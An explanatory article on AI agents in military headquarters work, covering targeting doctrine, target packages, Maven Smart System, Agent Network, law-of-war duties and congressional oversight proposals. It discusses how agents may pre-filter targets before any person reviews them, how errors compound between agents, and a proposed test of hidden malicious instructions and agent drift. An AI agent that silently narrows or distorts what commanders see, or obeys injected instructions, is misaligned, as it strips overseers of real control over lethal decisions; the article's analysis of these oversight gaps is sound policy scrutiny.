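# AI agents in military staff work: briefings, plans and target packages

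## Staff work, target packages and AI agents

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to pursue an assigned goal over several steps, choosing sources and using tools. Armed forces have begun to give agents the work that officers and analysts do in a headquarters: reading intelligence and summarising it for commanders, drafting plans, and assembling the files commanders use to approve targets. The United States runs Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI-enabled software for intelligence, targeting and command. In June 2026 it also launched Agent Network, a programme to have agents scan military data and present options to commanders. Both are decision-support systems, in which the software informs or recommends and a person keeps the authority to decide.

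In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer trace the US military staff system to a Napoleonic model some 200 years old and consider it too slow for present-day war. They want smaller staffs in which AI merges intelligence and recommends actions. The Pentagon's AI office paid for their study and Strohmeyer works at the AI company Scale AI, so it is advocacy as well as analysis. Military manuals still prescribe the old division of labour.

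### From a report to an order

A staff gathers information, drafts plans and prepares decisions for a commander. A US joint headquarters, which commands forces from several services, divides this work among numbered directorates. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine on targeting, describes their targeting duties. Intelligence (J-2) collects and analyses information, operations (J-3) directs the current fighting, logistics (J-4) tracks supplies, and plans (J-5) prepares longer-term plans. Civil-military operations (J-9) advises on civilians and protected sites. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, the orders that limit when forces may use their weapons.

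Suppose a report reaches the J-2 that a seaport can unload only a few ships at a time. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) uses a port of this kind as its worked example. Analysts compare the report with other sources and enter it in the intelligence picture. Planners then treat the port's limited capacity as a factor, deduce that heavy forces cannot land there quickly, and conclude that they should send a small force ahead to enlarge the port, agree with the host country on who uses it and when, and find an alternative. The commander hears this in a briefing, as one line among many. If the commander agrees, the advance force becomes part of the options under study, then a paragraph in the plan, then an order to a particular unit to sail on a particular date. The officer who receives the order sees the date and the task, but the original report, with any doubts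 its writer attached, is several documents earlier.

NATO divides this process into seven steps: initiation, mission analysis, development of courses of action, analysis of them, comparison, the commander's decision, and writing the plan. The US sequence in the Joint Targeting School's *Student Guide* (2017) is nearly identical. Time is short at every level, and NATO advises a headquarters to use no more than a third of the available time to reach its commander's decision, leaving the rest for subordinate units.

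Mission analysis is the early step in which the staff states the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026), in *MA-Bench*, a test of language models on exactly this step by a team mostly from Scale AI, list what it has to yield:

- the tasks that the higher order states or implies, and which of them are essential
- the limits on what the force may do
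- the established facts, and the assumptions that fill the gaps between them
- the questions that the commander needs answered before deciding
- the risks, both to the mission and to the troops
- the mission, restated in one sentence.

The synthetic packets in the test, which imitate real ones, hold ten to twelve documents and up to 243,000 characters, including intelligence summaries, a country study, legal annexes and the commander's first guidance. Some of the reporting is unconfirmed, and some of the figures conflict. Every later step builds on how the staff interprets this material, so a missed task or a guess written up as fact carries over into the plan. NATO rules address one version of this problem by requiring assumptions to be logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue, and by forbidding planners to assume that a dangerous enemy capability does not exist.

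A course of action is one worked-out option for carrying out the mission. US staffs usually develop no more than three. NATO doctrine requires each one to be feasible with the time and forces available, worth its likely cost, complete, clearly different from the others, and suited to the mission. The staff repairs or drops any option that fails these tests. The commander never sees the dropped options, so the staff makes much of the choice beforehand.

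Planners play the surviving options against the enemy's most likely and most dangerous moves, compare the options by criteria the commander has set, and recommend one. The Joint Targeting School warns its students not to turn the comparison into an equation, because it matters more that they can explain to the commander why one option is better. The commander may accept the recommendation, change it, merge two options or ask for a new one. The staff then expands the chosen option into a full plan, and orders follow.

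### How an object becomes a target

Targeting is part of this planning. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander is considering for action. NATO defines the term more broadly, as any area, structure, object, person or group against which forces can use a lethal or non-lethal capability. The United States has entered a formal reservation to NATO's definition.

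The US targeting cycle has six phases, which may overlap. The commander sets objectives and guidance. Targeting staff develop and rank targets, then match weapons or other capabilities to them. The commander decides, and forces receive their assignments. Units plan and carry out the missions, and analysts assess the results. The doctrine dates from 2018, but the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) still follows these six phases.

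Most of the paperwork is in the second phase and takes the form of lists. Someone nominates an object for development, which opens an electronic folder on it. When the folder meets the required standard, the object moves to a list of candidates. Intelligence agencies may then vet it, checking in particular whether it serves the function described in the folder. The commander asks for vetting where the risk of a mistaken description is high or the object may also serve civilians, because vetting everything would overload the agencies. Every target must be validated. A board or similar body checks that the candidate fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, and places it on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if certain kinds of attack are prohibited. A component, such as the air or land part of the force, then nominates it again, this time for action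 in a given period, and the commander approves a ranked list. A separate no-strike list holds hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places, which are not targets.

This is deliberate targeting, for objects that planners know about in advance. Dynamic targeting deals with those that turn up during current operations, usually within the current 24-hour period, and has six quick steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. It traditionally focuses on targets of opportunity, which planners either did not expect or knew about but did not select for the current cycle. Forces also generally use it against time-sensitive targets, which the joint force commander has singled out because they pose a direct danger or will soon be gone. A mobile missile launcher is the usual example. The same general standards of diligence apply, but the target's file may be less detailed at the time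 of the attack. Validation comes at the start of the fourth step, "target". An aircraft that carries both the sensor and the weapon can carry out the whole sequence itself, with a much shorter approval process.

### What a target package contains

A target package is the file on a proposed target that people use to decide whether to approve a strike. In US doctrine, an electronic folder stores the package's intelligence, operational, planning and legal information, and targeting staff condense this into a shorter target file for the planners.

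| Part of the package | Who contributes it | Who checks or approves it |
|---|---|---|
| What the object is, where it is, and the exact aimpoints | Intelligence analysts and targeting staff, with help from national agencies and allies; certified analysts measure precise coordinates | Intelligence agencies, if the commander asks for vetting; the validation board |
| Why it matters | The component that nominates it, which must link it to the commander's objectives | The validation board |
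| Proposed weapon and expected damage | Weapons specialists, normally with several solutions in order of effectiveness | The component commander |
| Expected civilian harm | Trained and certified estimators | The commander; above a set threshold, the Secretary of Defense or the President |
| Chance that the weapon reaches the target | Intelligence analysts, who describe the defences, and weapons specialists, who run the models | The component commander, as part of the plan |
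| Legal advice and restrictions | The staff judge advocate; J-9 on civilians and protected sites | The validation board |

The joint force commander has final responsibility for target validation and the ranked target list, but may delegate both tasks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow a casualty estimate alone to determine whether to strike or refer the case upward. But the commander sees little of the evidence, because targeting staff condense each folder into a brief, planners turn the briefs into a plan, and the commander normally gets a summary of that plan.

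### What makes a system an agent

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, describe a generic design for these systems. An operator supplies a goal but not the steps. An orchestrator splits the goal into tasks and keeps the work going. A language model interprets text and selects the next action. Tools connect the system to databases, sensors and other command systems. Memory carries material from one session to the next, so officers on the morning watch can use what the system stored overnight. The orchestrator can also delegate tasks to further agents and combine their results. In one scenario, a planning agent gives supply to one subagent, strike options to another and intelligence collection to a third, then merges their answers into courses of action.

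The design is an illustration, not the blueprint of any fielded system. Richard and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. They conclude that an agent that selects its own sources also determines part of what the commander will know, and so has a share in the decision. They also conclude that variation builds up along the chain because each step's output is the next step's input, so two runs from the same starting point can end in substantially different products.

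A chatbot that answers one question does much less than an agent. An officer asks how wide a river is and works out what to do with the answer, while the program neither stores the exchange nor takes a next step. Image recognition is narrower still, since it only labels objects. Maven uses language models and image recognition side by side, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around possible targets in satellite or drone video. Language models let analysts ask questions in ordinary words, and a former technology chief of the programme credits them with finding patterns across thousands of those detections and helping to develop courses of action.

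Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself. A staff agent produces a document or recommendation that a person must approve before it takes effect. This required approval distinguishes the two more than the software does, because the same agent would be part of an autonomous weapon if it were connected to a launcher with nobody in between.

### The bridge: an invented example

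An enemy brigade holds a town across a river, and a road bridge leads to it. The commander wants to cut the brigade off from its supplies. In the sequence below, an agent could attempt all the searching, calculating and drafting, while people check the results and make the decisions.

1. An agent receives the goal of finding out how the brigade gets its supplies. It searches several hundred reports and finds drone images of military trucks on the bridge on two nights, along with a note from a civil affairs team that villagers cross by day to reach a hospital. It drafts an intelligence summary, which a J-2 analyst checks and releases.
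2. A planning agent takes the summary as its input for mission analysis. It lists the brigade's dependence on the bridge as a fact, and as an assumption that no other crossing can carry trucks. Planners edit the draft and the commander approves it.
3. From the approved analysis, subagents work out three courses of action: break the bridge, block the road beyond it, or attack the trucks. The staff compares them. The commander picks the bridge, but wants it repairable, because friendly troops will need it later.
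4. The land component nominates the bridge. A targeting agent opens the folder, fills in location, function and images from databases, copies the reasoning from the plan, and compares the site with the no-strike list. The bridge is not on that list. The villagers' daily crossings are still a reason for the commander to ask for vetting, provided that the summary in step 1 mentioned them.
5. The validation board reviews the folder with the lawyer's advice and puts the bridge on the restricted list, with a note that the piers must survive.
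6. With the restriction as an input, an agent runs the weapon models and sets out options, such as dropping one span at night. A certified analyst measures the aimpoints, and a trained estimator works out the expected civilian harm for each weapon. That estimate depends on what the folder records about who uses the bridge, and when.
7. An agent condenses the folder into a one-page brief. The commander reads the brief, hears the staff's recommendation, and approves the bridge for attack or takes it off the list.
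8. If the commander approves, an agent drafts the order to the air unit and an officer issues it. After the strike an agent compares new images with the old ones and drafts a damage assessment. Once an analyst has released it, the assessment joins the reports that the agent in step 1 searches the next morning.

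## What official documents and demonstrations show

Most public knowledge of these systems comes from the Pentagon, which runs them, and from Palantir, the software company that built the largest one. Pentagon officials testify to Congress and speak at industry conferences, and Palantir publishes demonstrations and product descriptions. Both have reasons to present the software favorably, because the Pentagon needs funding from Congress and Palantir wants contracts. Their material describes in some detail what the software offers users, but includes very little about how often it is wrong or which steps an agent completes before a person looks at its work.

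### How Project Maven became Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to cope with drone video. Analysts at the time typically spent sixteen-hour days watching it for small anomalies, according to Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, his testimony to a House subcommittee. Stanley heads the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Maven's engineers expected that image-recognition models could search the video and alert analysts to anything of interest. In Stanley's account, the models worked, but analysts still had to transfer the results between eight unconnected screens and a set of PowerPoint slides. The team therefore sat engineers beside the users and built software around how the users made decisions.

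Google was an early partner in Maven but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place soon afterwards. According to CSIS, the Biden administration divided the programme in 2022. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and other imagery, took the image-recognition models, while the CDAO paid for the software licences and managed the functions that handle text. DefenseScoop (2026), a trade news site, quotes Palantir as saying that the move to the geospatial agency happened in 2023, when Maven became a programme of record there. A programme of record is a formally approved purchase with its own place in the Pentagon's budget.

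The name "Maven" covers the whole programme, including the image-recognition models, while Maven Smart System is the platform on which people see the results and act on them. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the platform a programme of record, a status other parts of Maven already had, by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) called the deadline ambitious. Feinberg also moved oversight of the platform to the CDAO and, as Bloomberg (2026) reported, put the Army in charge of all Maven contracts. Eight days before the deadline, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that Feinberg had ordered the change but did not say that officials had completed it.

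In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network. The Marine Corps describes Maven as government-owned and contractor-operated, meaning that a company runs the platform but the Pentagon owns the data in it.

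Every combatant command, a headquarters that directs US forces in a region or for a worldwide function, now uses Maven. Stanley wants it to cover supply chains, force readiness and budgets as well, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. By November, the Coast Guard was also seeking Maven, according to *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

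### From a sensor feed to a strike order

CSIS pieced together Maven's workflow from public demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documentation, press reports and interviews in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The workflow starts with data from many sources. Manson counted 179 in the version used in 2024 by Central Command, which covers the Middle East, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has risen a good deal since. The sources include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Maven also displays the positions of friendly forces and civilian populations. Many of the sensors use their own data formats, and analysts once had to consult separate systems and even collect printouts from terminals in different places. Palantir's software links each record to the facility or piece of equipment it describes and puts everything on one map.

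Image-recognition models then mark and label possible targets, and can count vehicles or people. An analyst reviews each label in the same interface. CSIS calls this review quick and straightforward, and concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour. It gives no figures for how long analysts spend on each label or how many they reject, so its conclusion is hard to assess. The review is also narrower than target validation, because confirming that an object is a truck does not establish that anyone may attack it.

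The user next selects a detection as a target. Palantir lists target management among Maven's six basic functions, so the target presumably stays in Maven while others work on it. An algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other means of attack, and the user compares them by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike from the same screen, and watches the effects through the same kinds of sensor feed that produced the detection.

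CSIS's account of the demonstrated strike includes none of the target folder work, legal advice and validation that US doctrine requires between the detection and the order. Units may well do all of this elsewhere in Maven or outside it, and a short demonstration could reasonably leave it out. But a viewer can't tell whether Maven would stop a user from ordering a strike before a board had reviewed the target. The measures CSIS mentions for comparing the options also don't include the expected harm to people nearby.

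### What language models add

Language models are available in Maven through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. Anthropic's Claude was the first to run there, but the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove it after a contract dispute in 2026. The Palantir documentation that CSIS quotes covers three tools.

Maven Threads works on documents the user uploads. A planner might load a week of intelligence summaries and ask where they conflict about an enemy unit. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that have access to an organisation's own information and tools. Maven Logic lets staff who can't program build, test and release functions that call a language model. One such function might extract the place and time from every incoming report and enter them in a table.

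All three are kits, so their effect on staff work depends on what each unit builds. Palantir calls the products of Agent Studio "interactive assistants", which suggests software that responds only when a user asks a question. Such an assistant has little agency on the scale Richard and colleagues use. The passages CSIS quotes do not show whether it can also choose its own sources.

Palantir's demonstrations go further than its documentation. In a 2023 video, an analyst asks an AI assistant about conditions on a battlefield, receives information and proposed courses of action, and moves parts of the plan forward in the same window. CSIS notes that the scenario was notional and showed capabilities that Palantir was still planning. In March 2026 the company published two examples of outside software working with Maven. In one, users could question an agent in plain language about objects that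 another company's system had detected. In the other, an agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. These examples show that the connections can work, but they are weak evidence of how an agent handles an ordinary day's data, because the seller chose the scenes, and in a scripted scene the reports arrive on time and agree with each other.

Before an officer can give intelligence to an ally, somebody has to check the rules on foreign disclosure, which is notoriously slow. Maven has a portal that tracks these requests, lets staff search a library of the rules with a language model, and automatically sends releasable products to partner networks. The portal may save staffs as much trouble as more dramatic functions do, but an error could expose a source or leave an ally without a warning.

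### Agent Network

Agent Studio lets each organisation make its own assistants, while the Pentagon wants Agent Network to provide a shared set. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the project in January 2026 in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's new name for the Pentagon. It is one of seven "pace-setting projects" and covers decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. Hegseth wanted each project's intended users to give a first demonstration within six months, and told the CDAO to measure how fast the projects were deployed and how much time they saved in operations. Agent Network is meant to embed agents in command systems such as Maven, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), which interviewed a senior CDAO official.

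The Department of War launched Agent Network on 25 June. In *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials say the network's agents will scan continuously and give commanders options within seconds. The CDAO leads the project with Pacific Command, Southern Command and European Command. The two named contractors are Palantir, which supplies the underlying command software, and Lumbra, a smaller company led by former soldiers and intelligence officers, which supplies orchestration technology.

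Perez, a reporter for the trade outlet MeriTalk, adds that the first uses will be military decision-making and "predictive targeting", and that units will draw agents from a common network so they don't have to build separate tools. Predictive targeting could mean forecasting where a known launcher will drive next, or which objects will become worth attacking. In the second case, the agent would be doing much of the work of nominating targets.

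Under the plan in CDAO's *Organization*, a web page on the office's work, the effort launched in June will first set up a framework for agents and then deploy "initial targeting agents within the first year". The office is also working with individual commands. Stanley told Congress in May that the office and European Command were developing an "Agentic Warfighting" initiative for that command, and that the office was helping to fund a tool for supply decisions in the Pacific.

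The Department did not name a language model in its announcement or give the number of agents. It also has not described which databases the agents can read or change, how the orchestrator divides a task, or when a person sees an unfinished product. Its only firm statement about limits is that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". That would be true of an agent that only sorts the morning's reports, but also of one that carries out every drafting step in the bridge example and leaves the commander only the final approval.

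### Everyday agents and wartime apps

The largest published numbers of agents come from GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general platform for commercial AI tools. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), and its first tools were certified for sensitive but unclassified information. Tools from OpenAI and xAI followed. In March 2026 Google added Agent Designer, which lets users make their own agents. Within five weeks users had made over 100,000, for tasks from analysing images to drafting reports, according to a Pentagon source cited in Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* (2026).

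Stanley gave Congress two examples. One agent searches the US Code, the compilation of federal statutes, to help staff meet legislative requirements. Another gives guidance on the law of armed conflict in real time. He presented these agents as replacements for manuals, but the second also comes close to the work of the staff judge advocate. Unlike a manual, an agent writes a new answer for each question, and a wrong answer may look the same as a right one.

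Evidence of quality is mostly anecdotal. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) reports that Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, told a conference about a short-staffed team that owed Congress a report. He told them to use GenAI.mil and do their best, and a week later they called the result their best report in five years. The team was judging its own work, and Glassman did not identify the report. He also said there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains in efficiency. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) reports that an intelligence security official was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents but considered it a major challenge to keep track of how each one performs.

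Transportation Command, which moves troops, cargo and the wounded for the other commands, has given the most concrete account of staff tools in wartime. When the war with Iran began in February 2026, the command put data specialists on the operations floor beside the officers. Ryan Samuelson, its chief data and AI officer, wanted a first working version of each tool within 24 hours. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the specialists made about 33 apps in the first two weeks, all connected to Maven, and that some are still in use.

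Two of the apps did classic staff work. The command's political adviser was receiving hundreds of pages of State Department cables, and the first app searched them as they arrived and summarised those likely to affect transport, for instance because a country had restricted flights over its territory. The second app produced the morning briefing from 24 hours of data on aircraft and cargo. When General Randall Reed, the commander, asked what had happened, it took about 15 seconds to list the movements and count the late ones. Samuelson estimated that a team of four or five people used to need hours for this.

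Anyone with the flight records can check one app's count of late aircraft, but the other app, the cable bot, has to judge which cables are relevant. If it wrongly leaves one out, the adviser can't tell from the summary that anything is missing. Neither the number of apps nor the 15-second figure would show such an omission.

### Why the user counts differ

In the latest count for Maven, a senior official said in September 2026 that it had more than 100,000 users. The latest for GenAI.mil, from a CDAO notice (2026), is over 1.6 million users by late June. Earlier counts for both platforms are hard to reconcile.

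Some of the confusion over how many people use Maven comes from extrapolation. CSIS took a reported 20,000 users in May 2025, applied Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months, and arrived at roughly 80,000. At about the same time, Stanley told Congress in writing that there were "over 50 thousand" users, close to the January count. He also mentioned a fourfold increase in users during the war, which fits neither figure unless he meant the Middle East alone. Future counts may be a poorer measure of regular use, because since October the Marine Corps has been telling its organisations to provide accounts for authorised personnel at every level, whether or not they go on to use Maven regularly.

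In June the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, gave a figure of 1.5 million for GenAI.mil's users. DefenseScoop (2026) reported this as the number of people using the platform, while The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* described them as daily users. Two weeks later the CDAO counted 1.6 million people who had ever used it. If both the daily figure and the CDAO's count were right, more than nine in ten people who had ever tried GenAI.mil would be using it every day. The 1.5 million is much more likely to be a running total. The CDAO's own figures also suggest light use, with nearly 40 million prompts from the first million users, or about 40 each.

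The counts of agents disagree even more. Stanley reported fewer in May than Glassman had in April, while The American Bazaar quoted an early May departmental statement with a figure in the hundreds of thousands. Stanley may have used an older number, or counted only agents deployed through one part of the platform.

| Platform | Date | People | Agents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | January 2026 | about 50,000 | | Harper, September article |
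| Maven | May 2026 | over 50,000 | | Stanley |
| Maven | September 2026 | over 100,000 | | Harper, September article |
| GenAI.mil | April 2026 | over 1.2 million | 100,000 | DefenseScoop |
| GenAI.mil | early May 2026 | over 1.3 million | hundreds of thousands | The American Bazaar |
| GenAI.mil | 14 May 2026 | over 1.2 million | over 60,000 | Stanley |
| GenAI.mil | 26 June 2026 | over 1.6 million | hundreds of thousands | CDAO |

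### Systems and designs outside the United States

NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025. *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the system was running at the alliance's supreme headquarters in Belgium and at a joint command in the Netherlands, and that a third headquarters, in Norfolk, Virginia, was due to receive it that spring. NATO advertises language models among the system's features. Vice Admiral James Morley, the deputy commander at Norfolk, said, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us." The Pentagon says it is advising Britain and other close allies on military AI.

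South Korean defence researchers have published a design for software that covers planning from mission analysis to the choice of a course of action. A language model would read the order from higher headquarters, and other models would interpret terrain and intelligence. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, write that several countries are developing such systems, but that secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature they are.

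*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest open description of an agent system for a headquarters. The system is designed for all three of Brazil's armed forces. An orchestrator delegates work to specialised agents, each of which can reach only the data and tools its job requires. The agents assess threats, compare forces, study purchases and suggest countermeasures. They must attach the chain of evidence behind each recommendation so that an officer can trace it back to the sources. A person must approve any recommendation that would affect operations or weapons before it can proceed.

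An agent's permissions depend on its work. Agents have the most freedom in administration, where they can query non-sensitive records and produce only reports. At the strategic level they may write analyses and scenarios, and at the operational level they may propose courses of action for a commander to approve. On a ship or aircraft an agent may read live sensor data, but it can only issue alerts and suggestions. Every instruction must come from an authenticated person or system in the chain of command and is logged. There are also checks for agents that have drifted from their assigned task and for outsiders posing as one of the agents.

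The gate comes just before recommendations take effect. By then, one agent may have passed a mistaken summary to another, and a third may have built a course of action on it. Braga and colleagues acknowledge that agents accumulate errors over long tasks. They call for intermediate checks and for limits on how long an agent works unsupervised, but have not yet specified where the checks would go.

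They have not built a prototype, but they do propose how to test one, in a simulated joint exercise with five kinds of measurement:

- how much sooner commanders receive options than they do from a purely human staff
- how closely the recommendations match courses of action written by experts
- what share of recommendations arrive with a complete chain of evidence
- how often hidden malicious instructions succeed, and how often the system notices an agent drifting from its task
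- how often people overrule the agents, and how long they take at the approval gate.

The Pentagon has published figures of the first kind for its own systems, but its announcement of Agent Network and Stanley's testimony include none of the other four.

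## What the rules require of the people in charge

When an agent drafts part of a target package, the people who use the draft keep every legal duty they had when officers wrote it themselves. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) explains that commanders, states and, where the law provides for it, individuals remain responsible for an unlawful attack whether or not AI helped to prepare it. The rules are much vaguer about how closely anyone must check an agent's work before relying on it.

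### Duties in an attack

The fullest written statement of these duties is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it, though it accepts distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as binding on its forces.

Distinction means that forces may not direct attacks at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a lawful target only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. In the invented example, the trucks on the bridge show that it contributes to the enemy's operations. But if the brigade has since left the town, destroying the bridge may bring no advantage, and a folder built on last week's images would not show that the brigade had left.

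Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no formula for deciding what is excessive. Software can estimate how many villagers will be near a bridge at two in the morning, but somebody has to judge whether that number is too high for the advantage. The commander makes this judgement on the information available at the time, so if an agent's summary leaves out a nearby hospital, both the estimate and the judgement go wrong.

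The duty of precaution applies most directly to staff work. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection. They must also choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful. The wording includes planners, so an analyst who releases an agent's draft can't leave all the checking to the commander. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so planners may make fewer checks on a missile launcher that is about to move than on a bridge they have watched for weeks.

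AI could raise this standard but also make it harder to meet. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) records supporters' claim that faster processing and pattern recognition will reduce human error and limit harm to civilians. If an agent can search every report about a site in a minute, it is harder to argue that the search was not feasible. But Just Security warns that the same speed leaves people less time for review, and that a system's accuracy may drop outside the conditions it was trained for. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell to 30% in snow. Maven has improved a great deal since, but even a correct label on a building does not show who uses it now. Old information can be as dangerous as a wrong label. According to reports that Just Security cites, commanders bypassed warnings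 about outdated intelligence before the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

### Directive 3000.09 and software that recommends

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and last updated it in 2023. The directive requires that weapons be designed so commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever they use force, and that senior officials review certain new weapons. It covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets a person has chosen.

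Software that finds or ranks targets falls under the directive if it is part of such a weapon. An agent that drafts a target package in a headquarters is not part of a weapon, so the directive does not clearly apply to it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls a proposal to extend the directive to planning and target selection a "big change". This suggests that the directive does not already cover them.

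Even for weapons, the central phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive is also only the department's own policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group calling for legislation, argues in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that federal law does not clearly stop an AI-enabled weapon from killing a person without real human control. The Pentagon can waive the directive, but the 2026 defence act requires it to tell the congressional defence committees which weapon a waiver covers, why, and for how long, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

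Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that the January 2026 AI strategy "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. This probably overstates the strategy's legal effect. In its July issue, the Arms Control Association still described the requirement as established, and the House committee that oversees the Pentagon drafted its bill in May to revise a directive that was still in force. The strategy may still affect how strictly officials apply the directive.

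### What the Pentagon has promised for Agent Network

Hegseth promised to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" when he released the January strategy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026). The strategy describes Agent Network as "unleashing AI agent development and experimentation" for battle management and decision support, in a passage the philosopher Jovana Davidovic quotes in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026). The quoted passage describes what agents should do but does not mention anyone checking them.

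The Department of War's June announcement went further, promising "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, and adherence to US legal and ethical obligations. It also stated that commanders "remain in charge of every decision", but it did not define the review a commander must carry out. It does not list the evidence a commander must see or require anyone to trace an option back to its sources. It also sets no minimum time for the review, so a commander could read an option for ten seconds or spend an hour in the target folder and be in charge of the decision either way.

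The promise that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" depends on the meaning of "select". Suppose an agent scans 500 objects and presents four to the commander, who chooses one. In the department's terms, the commander has selected the target. But the agent ruled out 496 objects before any person looked, and it may also have left out the best reason not to strike one of the four.

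Existing targeting doctrine partly fills this gap, because it still requires validation and gives the staff judge advocate a role in it. The department has not made clear how this fits with options that arrive "within seconds". That speed is plausible if agents draw on a list of targets that a board has already validated. If they propose new objects, the option on the commander's screen is only a nomination that still has to go through the slower checks.

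The promised testing also needs staff, and the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office that runs independent operational tests by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Just Security reports that the Trump administration has sharply reduced the resources for assessing civilian harm and reviewing operations afterwards. Agent Network's own testers may have enough money, but the department has not identified them or published the standard the agents must meet.

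### The hearing of 16 September

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that can investigate but not draft laws, held a hearing on these questions in September 2026. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses: Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, and Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston.

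Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. They reasoned that AI is doing more of the work of identifying and recommending targets, which leaves people less time to intervene. On this view, the danger comes from software that prepares decisions as well as from weapons that attack by themselves.

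Two of the witnesses' organisations had already published positions in June, with different emphases. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) asks companies and states not to supply AI for the kill chain at all. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) draws on its research into Israel's use of automated tools in Gaza and the loss of "meaningful human control" over force.

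No Pentagon official was on the witness list. Hegseth had given the department's general answer to such criticism at the Senate Armed Services Committee on 30 April. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," he told Senator Jacky Rosen, according to the Washington Examiner, adding that AI was not making lethal decisions. This does not settle the witnesses' objection, because a person can make every decision but base it on files that nobody had time to check.

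### Proposals in the defence bill

Congress could close the gap in Directive 3000.09 through the annual defence bill. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 draft, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would give the Pentagon a year to update its policies. The updated policies would have to cover AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. The committee expressly includes software for operational planning, target development, matching weapons to targets, and recommending attacks. That would cover most of what the agents do in the bridge example.

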